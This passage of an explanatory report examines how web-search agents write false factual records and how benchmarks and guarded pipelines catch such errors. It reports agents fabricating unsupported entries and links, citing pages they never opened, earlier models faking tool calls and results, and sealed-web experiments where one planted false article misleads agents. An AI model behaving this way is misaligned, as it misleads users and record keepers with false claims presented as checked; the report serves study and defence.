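# How web-search agents produce false factual records, and how pipelines catch the errors

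## How a search agent writes a factual record, and what can go wrong

A search agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that repeatedly plans, searches the web, reads and writes, with no person directing each step. People use search agents to answer questions, draft reports and fill in factual records, which are stored statements of facts about a person, thing or event, such as a database row, a biography or an encyclopedia entry. Much of the appeal is low cost. In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles structured biographies of politicians and officials for as little as $0.15 each. For a little-documented Luxembourg diplomat, it found 19 of 24 known facts, fully or in part, in about 25 minutes. The best of three human researchers took about seven hours to find the same number.

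Developers gave language models search partly to stop them from making things up. A model that answers from training alone has no information from after its cutoff date and tends to fill gaps with plausible text. Retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues described in 2020, fetches passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input, so that it has less to make up. By 2023, researchers were letting models choose their own searches, using the results of each to decide on the next. Google released a product based on this, called Deep Research, in late 2024. OpenAI followed in February 2025, and other companies did the same during that year. Every major provider now offers such a mode, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026).

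### The loop

Suppose a local-government database needs a ten-field record on Edvin Marlock, deputy harbour master of the town of Eastmere. A retired hurdler with the same name is better known. Both men and the town are fictional.

The agent starts with an instruction and ten empty fields. The model writes out what is missing and turns one gap into a query, such as the name plus "Eastmere harbour". A program sends the query to a search engine and returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of a line or two. The model picks some results to open, and the program pastes their text into the model's context, which is the text it can draw on at that moment. The model condenses what looks useful into notes, then repeats the process starting from those notes. A newspaper profile mentions that Marlock used to inspect port safety, so the next query is about that job. When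 the fields are full or the agent reaches its search limit, the model writes the record. The log of all these steps is called the agent's trajectory.

Real runs follow the same pattern at greater length. The agent that Zhu and colleagues built made 10 to 23 searches and inspected 12 to 20 documents per official, on average. The full text of those documents typically totaled about 300,000 tokens (word fragments), of which the agent kept excerpts totaling about 30,000. Condensing the text improved the records. Those that a model filled in from the excerpts scored 8.5 points higher on F1, which combines accuracy with completeness, than records based on Wikipedia pages. Records filled in from the full documents scored only 3.7 points higher than the Wikipedia-based ones.

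Condensing can also separate facts from their sources. In many deep research systems, searcher agents compress pages, researcher agents write notes from the compressed versions, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can change as they pass between agents.

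Search agents find it harder to write an accurate record of a deputy harbour master than of a cabinet minister. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 questions about government services. Mean accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones. The questions covered matters like benefits and deadlines rather than officials. But Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because authoritative local sources are scarce in training data, and that explanation should apply at least as strongly to Marlock.

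### Four errors in one record

Here is the record that an agent might produce. Six of the ten values are right.

| Field | What the agent wrote | Source it cited | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Edvin Marlock | Town staff page | Right |
| Date of birth | 9 May 1988 | Sports database | The hurdler's birthday: **entity conflation** |
| Place of birth | Eastmere | Local newspaper | Right |
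| Education | Law degree, 2009 | None | No retrieved page mentions his education; he studied marine engineering: **fabrication** |
| Current office | Deputy harbour master | Town staff page | Right |
| Took office | June 2023 | Council minutes | Right, but the date is in the newspaper, not the minutes: **misattribution** |
| Previous post | Port safety inspector | Local newspaper | Right |
| Employer | Eastmere Port Authority | Town staff page | Right |
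| Reports to | Harbour master Ada Quill | None | Quill retired last spring: **stale fill-in** |
| Term ends | December 2027 | Town staff page | The council has since cut the term to December 2026 |

A fabrication is a claim, meaning one checkable statement, that nothing the agent retrieved supports. The template for Marlock's entry had a slot for education, the search turned up nothing, and the model supplied something typical of a public official. The entry would be a fabrication even if Marlock had studied law, because the agent found no evidence for it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reports that one open-source agent, asked for an Amazon purchase link, made one up without visiting Amazon. In *Beyond Fluency*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding helpfulness in training leads a model to cover a failed step with plausible text instead of reporting the failure. Their position paper,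 written by Google staff, offers no new measurements, so this diagnosis is informed opinion.

A misattribution credits a claim to a source that does not support it, even if another source does. In Marlock's record, the agent took the date from the newspaper but cited the council minutes, which it had also read. The date is right, but anyone who checks the minutes will wrongly conclude that the agent invented it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) distinguish misattribution from fabrication in the same way in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, whose PING classification sorts agent errors by the stage at which they arise. They search everything the agent retrieved, and count a misattribution if an uncited page supports the claim and a fabrication if none does.

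Entity conflation merges facts about two people or things, often with the same name, into one record. An agent can copy a birthday correctly from an accurate sports database but attach it to the wrong person. Published biographies have contained the same kind of error. An agent can also identify someone on very little evidence. In a trajectory that *SearchAuditor* (2026) reproduces, an agent had to name a person from three biographical clues. The search results included a crossword-solver page whose snippet pointed to a South Sudanese surname, and the agent incorrectly answered with a well-known person who has that surname.

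A stale fill-in is an outdated fact from the model's training, used where the search found nothing current. The model's training text named Ada Quill as harbour master, and no retrieved page named a successor. Zhan and colleagues would also count this entry as a fabrication, since no retrieved page supports it. The separate name is useful because the cause is different. The value was once true, so it looks right even to someone who knows Eastmere a little. The label "Reports to" gives no sign that the answer may have changed, and *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that agents fall back on outdated assumptions when the wording of a request doesn't show which facts need checking.

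It is less clear how common stale fill-ins still are. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) reports that newer agents build their answers mainly from fetched pages. It cites a rise in the share of ChatGPT web-search runs whose searches were tied to the current year, from 6% in January 2026 to 87% in May. But its own test used shoppers' questions about businesses, which usually have a current page to fetch. A model can also still endorse an outdated claim when it has the current page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) put the up-to-date Wikipedia page directly into the prompt of qwen3-8b, a small open model. It endorsed the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases, down from 16 when it had to find the page itself.

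### Four questions about a citation

A link beside a claim makes the claim look checked, even if the cited page doesn't exist, the agent never opened it, the page doesn't support the claim, or the claim is false.

The easiest thing to check is whether a cited page exists. Rao and colleagues requested each cited address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, which meant that a real page had gone offline, and as hallucinated if it didn't. They classed between 3% and 13% of links as hallucinated, depending on the system. The archive is incomplete, so these can include real pages that nobody archived.

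A reader who sees only the finished record cannot tell whether the agent opened the page. A source ledger, which logs the pages an agent retrieved, shows this. Walters and colleagues logged the searches of GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and found that it opened no page in 53.6% of the episodes in which it searched. In one of them, the model had to judge whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier, but the model ran a single search of PayPal's own site, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing the company.

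Walters and colleagues ran seven model set-ups on identical search results. Across them, answers given without opening a page were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the agent cited a page it had opened. This gap could exist just because agents skip pages more often on harder questions, but a further test makes the skipped reading itself a more likely cause. One model, gemma-4-31b, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

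A model may also answer from memory and then look for a link to attach. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes between a page that supports an answer and a page the model used to produce it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes something close to this on BrowseComp, an older test of hard-to-find facts. On many questions, the agent's first guess came from memory, and it used one or two searches to confirm the guess. This does no harm when the memory is right, but when it is out of date, the confirming search is the last chance to notice.

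Support means that the page, read in full, backs the specific claim. Checking that a source exists does not establish this. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers and trial records and found that only 37.4% fully supported the sentence they accompanied; another 46.7% gave partial support. Support is harder to judge when a record conflates two people with the same name. The sports database does support the statement that Edvin Marlock was born on 9 May 1988, so a checker that compares only names and dates will pass it. To catch the error, the checker must also confirm that the page is about the right Edvin Marlock.

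The last field of the record shows why the truth of an entry has to be a separate question. The town's staff page exists, the agent opened it, and it gives December 2027 as the end of Marlock's term. But the entry is false, because the council shortened the term and nobody updated the page. An audit would find no fault in how the agent read it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) lists outdated pages outranking newer ones in search results as a common cause of such errors, because the agent then never sees the correction.

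Much of the research on citations deliberately doesn't measure whether claims are true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) told its human raters to ignore whether the source was correct. *RARR* (2022) counted a sentence as attributed if any one piece of evidence supported it, even when another contradicted it. Both choices are reasonable for measuring faithfulness to sources, but the names of the scores can mislead. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called "Fact Check" that measures whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true, so Marlock's term date would pass. *CompareDR* (2026) gives each claim one verdict on its original citation and another on its truth, for which the judge may use other evidence.

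### What a small error rate does to a record

Even when an agent gets each field right most of the time, most of its records can contain an error. If each field is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a record of *n* fields is entirely correct with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% accuracy per field, a 20-field record has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being entirely correct, and a ten-field record like Marlock's has about a 60% chance. For 95% of 20-field records to be entirely correct, the agent would need about 99.7% accuracy on each field.

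Independence is a strong assumption, and it most obviously fails when the agent conflates two people. An agent that mistakes the hurdler for the harbour official may get the birthday, birthplace, school and spouse all wrong. If errors always occurred together, 95% of records would be perfect and the other 5% would be wrong in every field, with the same total number of wrong fields as before. In an intermediate case, the agent picks the wrong person for 4% of records and gets every field in them wrong, while scattered errors bring the overall share of wrong fields to 5%. About 78% of records then have no errors.

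Correlated errors therefore produce fewer bad records, but each bad record contains more errors. Checking a single field exposes a record that is wrong throughout, whereas the same check misses most of the flawed records when errors are scattered. However, a check for contradictions between fields won't catch a record whose fields all describe the wrong person, because the hurdler's birthday agrees with the hurdler's school years.

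Errors in real results appear to cluster. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had agents fill large tables from the web, usually with hundreds of cells or more. The best system on whole tables, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3, scored 57.3% on single cells, 37.8% on rows and 5.1% on complete tables. If cell errors were independent at that rate, about 6% of rows in a five-column table would be fully correct, and essentially no complete tables would be. So the errors must concentrate in some rows and some tables, although the scores also penalise missing entries and the tables vary in difficulty. These scores come from 2025 models and are now out of date, but the gap between partial and complete correctness has persisted. In *DeepSearchQA* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Research agent scored 81.9% on F1 and got 66.1% of its answers fully correct.

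The biographies by Zhu and colleagues come closest to Marlock's record, and about 90% of their claims were correct by the study's standard. The reference biographies for a sample of 18 officials averaged 32 claims. If each claim had a 90% chance of being correct and errors were independent, only about 3% of biographies that long would be free of mistakes. The true share is probably higher, for the reasons above. The 90% figure is also approximate, because a model decided which claims belonged in the reference set by checking them against pages that the agents had collected. This is closer to testing whether the pages support a claim than whether it is true. Human reviewers who searched the web themselves agreed with the model's verdicts 88.2% of the time, so the rate of disagreement, about 12%, is similar to the 10% error rate being measured.

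### Unguarded agents and guarded pipelines

The agent that wrote Marlock's record was unguarded, meaning that one model planned, searched, read and wrote straight to the database. A guarded pipeline uses the same kind of agent but adds fixed rules, verifiers and escalation. Verifiers are programs, models or people that check a claim before it enters the record. Escalation means passing a doubtful record to a stronger check or a person. The pipeline also permits abstention, which means leaving a field blank or entering "not found".

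Some pipelines guard against confusing people who share a name before the research begins. Zhu and colleagues anchor each target with a full name, birth year, nationality and known offices, and the agent must match pages against these. One of their targets, the Greek diplomat Christos P. Panagopoulos, shares his name with a physicist who dominates the results of a plain search. Over 20 rounds of searching, the agent distinguished the two by the diplomat's middle initial, birthplace, legal training and career dates, and none of the 25 sources it kept concerned the physicist. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles the public work of named experts, first runs one search and one model call to decide whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the tool asks the user to choose, or stops when no user is present.

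Other safeguards separate searching from writing. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, the searching agent stores excerpts with their sources, and a second model, the coder, fills in the fields. The coder cannot search and is instructed not to add facts that its input does not support. Under that rule, the fields for Marlock's education and superior would stay blank, because no stored excerpt covers either. Errors can still get through, because software confirms that the output files are present and complete, but nobody reviews the claims before the record is final. In the Luxembourg case, the record listed "Loyalist" as if it were a party office. Sinha and colleagues argue for checking every step of the loop and abstaining whenever confidence falls below a threshold that depends on how serious a mistake would be.

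A full set of guards would probably catch four of the five faults in the Marlock case. The identity anchors would reject the sports database, the two unsupported entries would stay empty, and a verifier that compared the starting date with the council minutes would send the agent back to find the newspaper. The term date would still get through because, although wrong, it matches its cited source. Catching it would require either a rule that fields that may change need a second, more recent source, or a person to phone the town hall.

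## Experiments where there is nothing true to find

Two of the ten fields in Edvin Marlock's record, his education and his superior, should have been blank. This kind of error is hard to prove in a real record, because a graduation list on some unopened page might confirm the law degree. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing questions that they know have no answer, or for which they know the agent can't find evidence.

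### Three designs and the controls they need

Some researchers ask about something invented, such as a made-up illness or election. Others take a question that has an answer and change one detail so that nothing fits all the conditions. Both methods produce no-answer queries, where the correct response is to say that no answer exists or can be found. A third method is to keep the original question but delete the supporting pages from the search index. The answer still exists, and the model may remember it, but the agent can't find evidence for it.

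A program that always replied "no answer" would get full marks on a test made up entirely of no-answer queries. Each design therefore also needs answerable queries as controls. These should resemble the no-answer queries as closely as possible, ideally with a nearly identical answerable query for each no-answer one.

For an invented illness, the matched control is a real illness about equally obscure, with the question worded the same way. A famous illness is a poor control because a model can tell it from an invented one by familiarity alone. For an altered question, the control is the original. An agent that can't solve the original may reject the altered version only because it gives up on questions of that kind. When researchers remove pages from an index, they need a run with the pages left in. They also need a run without search to measure how much the model can answer from memory.

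When each no-answer query has an answerable twin, the useful measure is the difference between the agent's refusal rates on the two sets. An agent that refuses 80% of the no-answer queries and 10% of their twins can usually tell them apart. An agent that refuses 80% of both can't, even though it scores the same on the no-answer queries.

### Concepts that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) report the largest test with invented subjects. They recombined pieces of real names into 62,411 plausible ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". To exclude existing names, they discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search also flagged 4.6% of a sample as possibly real, but leaving those out did not change the findings.

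Six small open models then answered questions about each name, and another model judged whether each reply abstained. The models wrongly affirmed that the thing existed 16.2% of the time on average when asked directly, but invented a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant. So models often define a thing they would have called non-existent if asked whether it existed.

This difference matters for factual records because template fields are questions of the second kind. A field labelled "Education" presupposes that there is an education to report. A pipeline could first ask whether the sources contain anything on the subject and only then ask for the value, but Jung and Gonen did not test this.

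Averaged over all the basic question types, Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain 73.3% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 7.3% of the time. Newer and larger models are not clearly better. On a subset of about 1,000 invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash affirmed the existence of 6.3% but supplied a meaning for 41.6%. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version supplied a meaning for 50.9%, about twice the rate of the 8-billion version.

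Jung and Gonen also ran the control with real concepts, both common and rare. The models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on common real ones too, so part of their good scores reflects a general reluctance to answer. The comparison with rare concepts is more relevant to someone like Marlock. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Jung and Gonen take this to mean that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests. The strong correlation also suggests that models have trouble telling the two apart, although it doesn't show that the abstention rates are equal.

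Even a refusal can introduce errors. Jung and Gonen closely read 64 replies that declined to answer and found that 17% contained false information about a related subject. If an agent stores such a reply in its notes, the false claim may remain there after the refusal is dropped.

The models in these experiments had no search, so the results apply less directly to search agents. Jung and Gonen noticed informally that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain on the invented names, probably because the search returns no matches. They expect search to help less with rare subjects, which return some matches. A search for Marlock would return plenty of pages, most of them about the hurdler. *PHANTOMBENCH* therefore measures how readily the model inside an agent makes up missing information, but not how often the complete agent would.

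### One altered detail

Zhan and colleagues tested complete agents. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks and mainly audits agents' working steps, but it includes 25 no-answer queries and 25 answerable ones. To make the no-answer queries, they took puzzles with several clues and changed one clue in each. In a puzzle asking for the first footballer from his birth country to play in the English Premier League, they changed his star sign from Taurus to Scorpio. In another, they moved the sinking of a ship from Easter Sunday to Halloween. They spent about 30 minutes on each altered query, confirming that no answer fitted all the clues.

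To reject the footballer puzzle, an agent has to check every clue and treat a single mismatch as decisive. It has to do the same to reject the hurdler's birthday when the name matches but the job does not. Only a rejection counts as correct, so an agent that names the footballer and points out that the star sign is wrong gets no credit, even though that might be a sensible answer.

Zhan and colleagues ran each query twice and counted it as correct if either run was right. They also published the share of all 50 queries on which each agent reported no answer. The last column gives a rough count of the answerable queries each agent refused, calculated by subtracting the no-answer queries it rejected from all the queries on which it reported no answer. The count could be off by a few, because up to three queries per agent had different outcomes in the two runs.

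| Agent | Correct on 25 answerable | Correct on 25 no-answer | Overall | Answerable queries refused (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 13 |
| Grok | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Gemini | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Always answers "not found" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25 |

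The last row shows a hypothetical agent that refuses every question. It scores 0.50 overall, higher than every system tested. Salesforce's agent scores highest among the real ones, though it answers none of the answerable questions correctly. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for choosing an agent.

Which agent scores higher also depends on the mix of questions. If a share *u* of the questions has no answer, overall accuracy is (1 − *u*) times the score on answerable questions plus *u* times the score on unanswerable ones. OpenAI's agent scores 0.28 whatever the mix. Salesforce's agent scores 0.80*u*, so it beats OpenAI's only when more than 35% of the questions have no answer. In a database where one field in ten should be blank, Salesforce's agent would score 0.08.

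The refusal counts lead to different conclusions than the accuracy scores. Salesforce's agent refused about 20 of the 25 answerable queries and about 20 of the 25 no-answer ones, so it showed no sign of telling them apart. Zhan and colleagues say only OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents distinguish the two kinds of query. But Perplexity's refused more answerable queries (about 13) than no-answer ones (8), when it should have done the reverse. Qwen's had the widest gap in the right direction, refusing 18 no-answer queries and about 12 answerable ones, but with 25 queries of each kind, even that gap could be due to chance.

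Salesforce's result may reflect honest failure rather than indiscriminate refusal. Zhan and colleagues chose the answerable queries because those queries had led two other agents into many errors, so these were unusually hard. An agent that searches, fails and reports that it found nothing has behaved well, and in a factual record a blank is usually better than a wrong entry. Pairing each altered query with its answerable original would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the agent solved the original footballer puzzle and rejected the altered one, it must have noticed the star sign. Zhan and colleagues do not present their answerable queries as the originals of the altered ones, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

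### False premises in questions about the news

People also introduce false details by accident, when they misremember a name or mix up two events. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots with web search on questions from same-day BBC reporting (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The main test had 2,100 multiple-choice questions, and the best systems answered over 90% correctly.

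The team gave four of the systems 100 additional English questions, each containing a false premise. One asked what share of a policy programme the White House had carried out according to the Heritage Foundation, but the BBC article credited its figure of 53% to another organisation. Another asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, using a description that the article had applied to the nine victims. Each question had five ordinary options and a sixth, "Insufficient information to answer".

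Accuracy on ordinary questions from the same days was between 88% and 96%. On the false-premise questions, Grok 4 fell to 70%, Gemini 3 Pro to 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 46% and GPT-5 to 19%. Random guessing among six options would score about 17%.

Suzgun and colleagues also checked whether each model's reasoning flagged the false premises. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of them, Claude 78%, Grok 59% and GPT-5 36%. Claude often flagged a false premise and still gave a wrong answer, while Grok answered correctly more often than it flagged the premise. The team suggests that Grok's search often returned the correct facts even when its reasoning missed the false premise. They treat the gap between flagging and answering correctly as tentative because they tested only four models. If a person will review the record, a flag is useful even beside a wrong answer because it shows the reviewer where to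 look.

The ordinary and false-premise questions are more closely matched than anything in DeepHalluBench, since both sets came from the same news service and the same days. But the ordinary questions did not offer the sixth option, "insufficient information", so they can't show whether Grok chooses it too readily when an answer exists. This matters because the paper's abstract treats accuracy on the false-premise questions as the rate of abstention. If abstaining was always correct, a model that always chose the sixth option would have scored 100%. The multiple-choice format also makes the questions easier. In a one-day check with ordinary questions, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points when the models had to write their own answers.

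A pipeline with safeguards can also receive a wrong premise. If a clerk mistypes the birth year used to identify the subject, the agent must either reject every correct page or ignore the mismatch.

### Taking the evidence away

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) separates what an agent remembers from what it can find. Fan and colleagues first had models answer BrowseComp questions without tools. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts.

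The researchers then gave the models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents, from which they had removed every page that supported the right answer. The remaining pages were either irrelevant or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't contain the answer. Every model did worse with this tool than with no search at all. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%, and the average over six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

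Fan and colleagues regard this as a failure because they think a robust agent should discount unhelpful results and keep a plausible answer from memory. An agent that left a field blank whenever it found no support for a value would score zero on this test. Someone who maintains a factual record would want that behavior, even when the model could supply the right answer from memory.

The drop could mean that the agents looked, found nothing and said so, or that the hard negatives led them to wrong answers. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how often each happened. Fan and colleagues favour the second explanation, and their analysis of the agents' searches gives it some support. More than half of the queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. Even with the supporting pages restored, agents that retrieved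 such a page used it in their reasoning or answer less than a third of the time. These findings make it less likely that the agents checked the evidence carefully and then abstained, but a count of the blank answers would settle the question.

Fan and colleagues wrote LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions, to test search without help from memory. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, drawn from sources such as film databases, sports results and earthquake catalogues. They left out widely reported events because the models' recent training data might already have included them. All eleven models scored below 2% without tools.

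With search, the models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. To check whether the new questions were harder, Fan and colleagues gave both sets to people who had not helped to write them. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is fairly convincing evidence that the models lost points because they could no longer rely on memory.

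Every LiveBrowseComp question has an answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents stop searching when there is nothing to find. Its results do show that a BrowseComp score overstates how well an agent will do on subjects missing from its training, which include almost everything in a record about a deputy harbour master.

### When the tool is missing

A search can also fail for technical reasons, such as a lost connection or an expired password. The agent might then report the failure or write up results it never received. Developers test a related case by asking a model to use a tool it doesn't have.

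Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, has separate sections on false premises and "input hallucinations". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card, Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on prompts that called for a missing capability, against 61.8% for the best earlier model. On prompts with missing context, it scored 93.8%, against 80.8%. Earlier models had often written fake tool calls and fake results, as if a database had responded. Mythos Preview instead stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

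The improvement on false premises was smaller, from 76.0% to 80.0%, perhaps because a false detail in a question is harder to notice than a missing tool. A search that runs normally but returns nothing useful is probably also harder to notice, since the agent can always try another query or accept a weak match. LiveBrowseComp comes closer to that situation with its stripped index, but it does not include a count of honest "not found" replies.

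A guarded pipeline can catch failed and empty searches without relying on the model. The program that runs the searches can record each error or empty result in the source ledger, and reject any claim that cites a search with no results.

### Why accuracy scores reward a guess

Models may guess partly because developers grade them in a way that rewards guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

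Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that guessed the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would put about 997 false dates into a database and still outscore a model that left them all blank.

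Now let each wrong answer cost *c* points. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, the grader sets *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

With a confidence threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. The penalty rises to 3 points at 75% (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which is an error), 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test's instructions so that a model can adjust to it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

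The rule can be applied to the agents in DeepHalluBench using the approximate refusal counts, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a refusal. Salesforce's agent gave about 10 wrong answers and no right ones, for a total of −10. OpenAI's gave 7 right answers and about 32 wrong ones, for −25, and Gemini's total is about −37. An agent that refused every question would score 0, higher than all six, even though this penalty favors answering whenever an agent is more than 50% confident. The questions were chosen to cause errors, so the totals are a poor guide to everyday use. But they show how much information an accuracy score can lose by counting wrong answers and refusals alike.

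DeepHalluBench gives a full point for refusing a query that has no answer. If an agent estimates that a query has probability *q* of having no answer, its expected score is *q* for refusing and *p* for answering, so it should refuse whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Half of the queries have no answer and the rest are very hard, so an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by refusing every query.

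Other graders give partial credit for abstaining. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a real person or thing, and awards one point for each correct fact or one point for declining to answer. A model therefore expects a higher score from answering if it expects to get more than one of the three facts right. This requires an average confidence above one third, which is a low threshold for a biography.

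Developers have begun to use such penalties in training as well as in tests. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods, TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1, and another that trains a separate model for each penalty. A model trained with a single fixed penalty learns a single confidence threshold, which is awkward for a database where a wrong date of birth does more harm than a wrong hobby. The paper's new method is meant to let one model follow different thresholds, and its developers report that it largely preserves the model's general abilities.

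All these schemes assume that the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *CalibraRL* (2026) tested this on a model that answers from retrieved passages. Accuracy rose with confidence but generally stayed below it, with an average gap of about 32 percentage points. The model was more than 80% confident in many of its wrong answers. If the same gap held at 80% confidence, answers given with that confidence would be right only about half the time. Under a 75% threshold, which deducts 3 points for a mistake, the model would still give those answers and lose about one point per answer on average.

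A pipeline can correct an agent's stated confidence by testing the agent on records with known answers and measuring how often it is right at each confidence level. The test records have to resemble the real ones, because accuracy measured on cabinet ministers would overstate the agent's accuracy on harbour officials. The test set also needs fields that should stay blank, or an agent that never leaves a field blank could still pass.

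## Experiments that plant false or misleading pages

The drop in LiveBrowseComp scores was hard to interpret because the test did not distinguish agents that gave up from agents misled by irrelevant pages. Researchers can separate the two by planting a page with a specific false answer and counting how often agents repeat it.

Someone with a grudge against Edvin Marlock might put up a page, styled like a local news site, falsely reporting that the council dismissed him in March. An agent could then find the page, copy the date correctly and cite it. As with the end date of Marlock's term, the entry would be false even though the cited page supports it, so the error would be neither fabrication nor misattribution. Unlike no-answer queries, which test whether an agent will write something without a source, planted pages test whether it can tell a bad source from a good one.

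Most of these experiments use a sealed test web, which has no connection to the internet and is either a fixed collection of pages or a program that imitates a search engine. The researchers know which pages are false and can run the same question with and without them. Planting pages on the live web is more realistic because real search engines determine who sees them. But researchers can't repeat a search on an otherwise identical live web without the planted pages, other people may copy the pages, and news coverage of the experiment changes what later searches return.

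### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four sealed webs about invented laws, companies and events. GPT-5 wrote the 15,476 linked articles, spread over 77 sites, including news, research, blog and conspiracy sites. Each site had a credibility score, and 43% were unreliable by design. The final test had 587 questions with known answers. To rule out answers from memory, they had dropped every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without search in at least two of four attempts.

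The agents could search freely for up to 100 rounds and open any article in the results. In the second condition, a single false article written for that question appeared at the top of the first list of ten results. Nothing else changed, so any consistent difference in accuracy must come from the false article.

One question was about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented Agent Accountability Act. At least four independent articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gave $8.7 million, cited a made-up "Whitfield–Sato Compliance Review" and attributed the lower figure to an early draft of the law.

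Six OpenAI models answered every question ten times in each condition.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The two smallest models failed almost every question even without the false article, so their results can't be used to measure its effect. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

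The agents hardly changed how they searched when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls (searches and article readings) per question without the article and 6.61 with it. The agents' stated confidence also stayed high, although their accuracy fell sharply. On the penalty question, for example, GPT-4o ran one search, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

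More reading did not always help. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles on the penalty question, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million. On another question it made 162 tool calls and put the events in the wrong order.

Counting sources would have settled the penalty question. Suppose each article is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the only two candidate figures start out equally likely. Each article then multiplies the odds in favor of its figure by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The correct figure has three more articles behind it than the false one, so the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, in its favor. But if the four truthful articles had all copied the same press release, they would count as one source and the odds would be even.

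To check that the questions were fair, Shah and Ozgur gave 50 of them to people using the same search tool. These participants scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The 93% may be inflated, because participants apparently answered each question in both conditions, and those who saw the clean version first might have remembered the answer. But the gap between 93% and 18% is too large for that to explain.

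The experiment did not measure how much the top position mattered, because Shah and Ozgur did not test the false article at lower ranks. They hypothesize that agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. Convenience is another possible explanation. They report that agents usually had to piece the true answer together from several articles, whereas the planted article contained a complete one.

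### Getting the false page found

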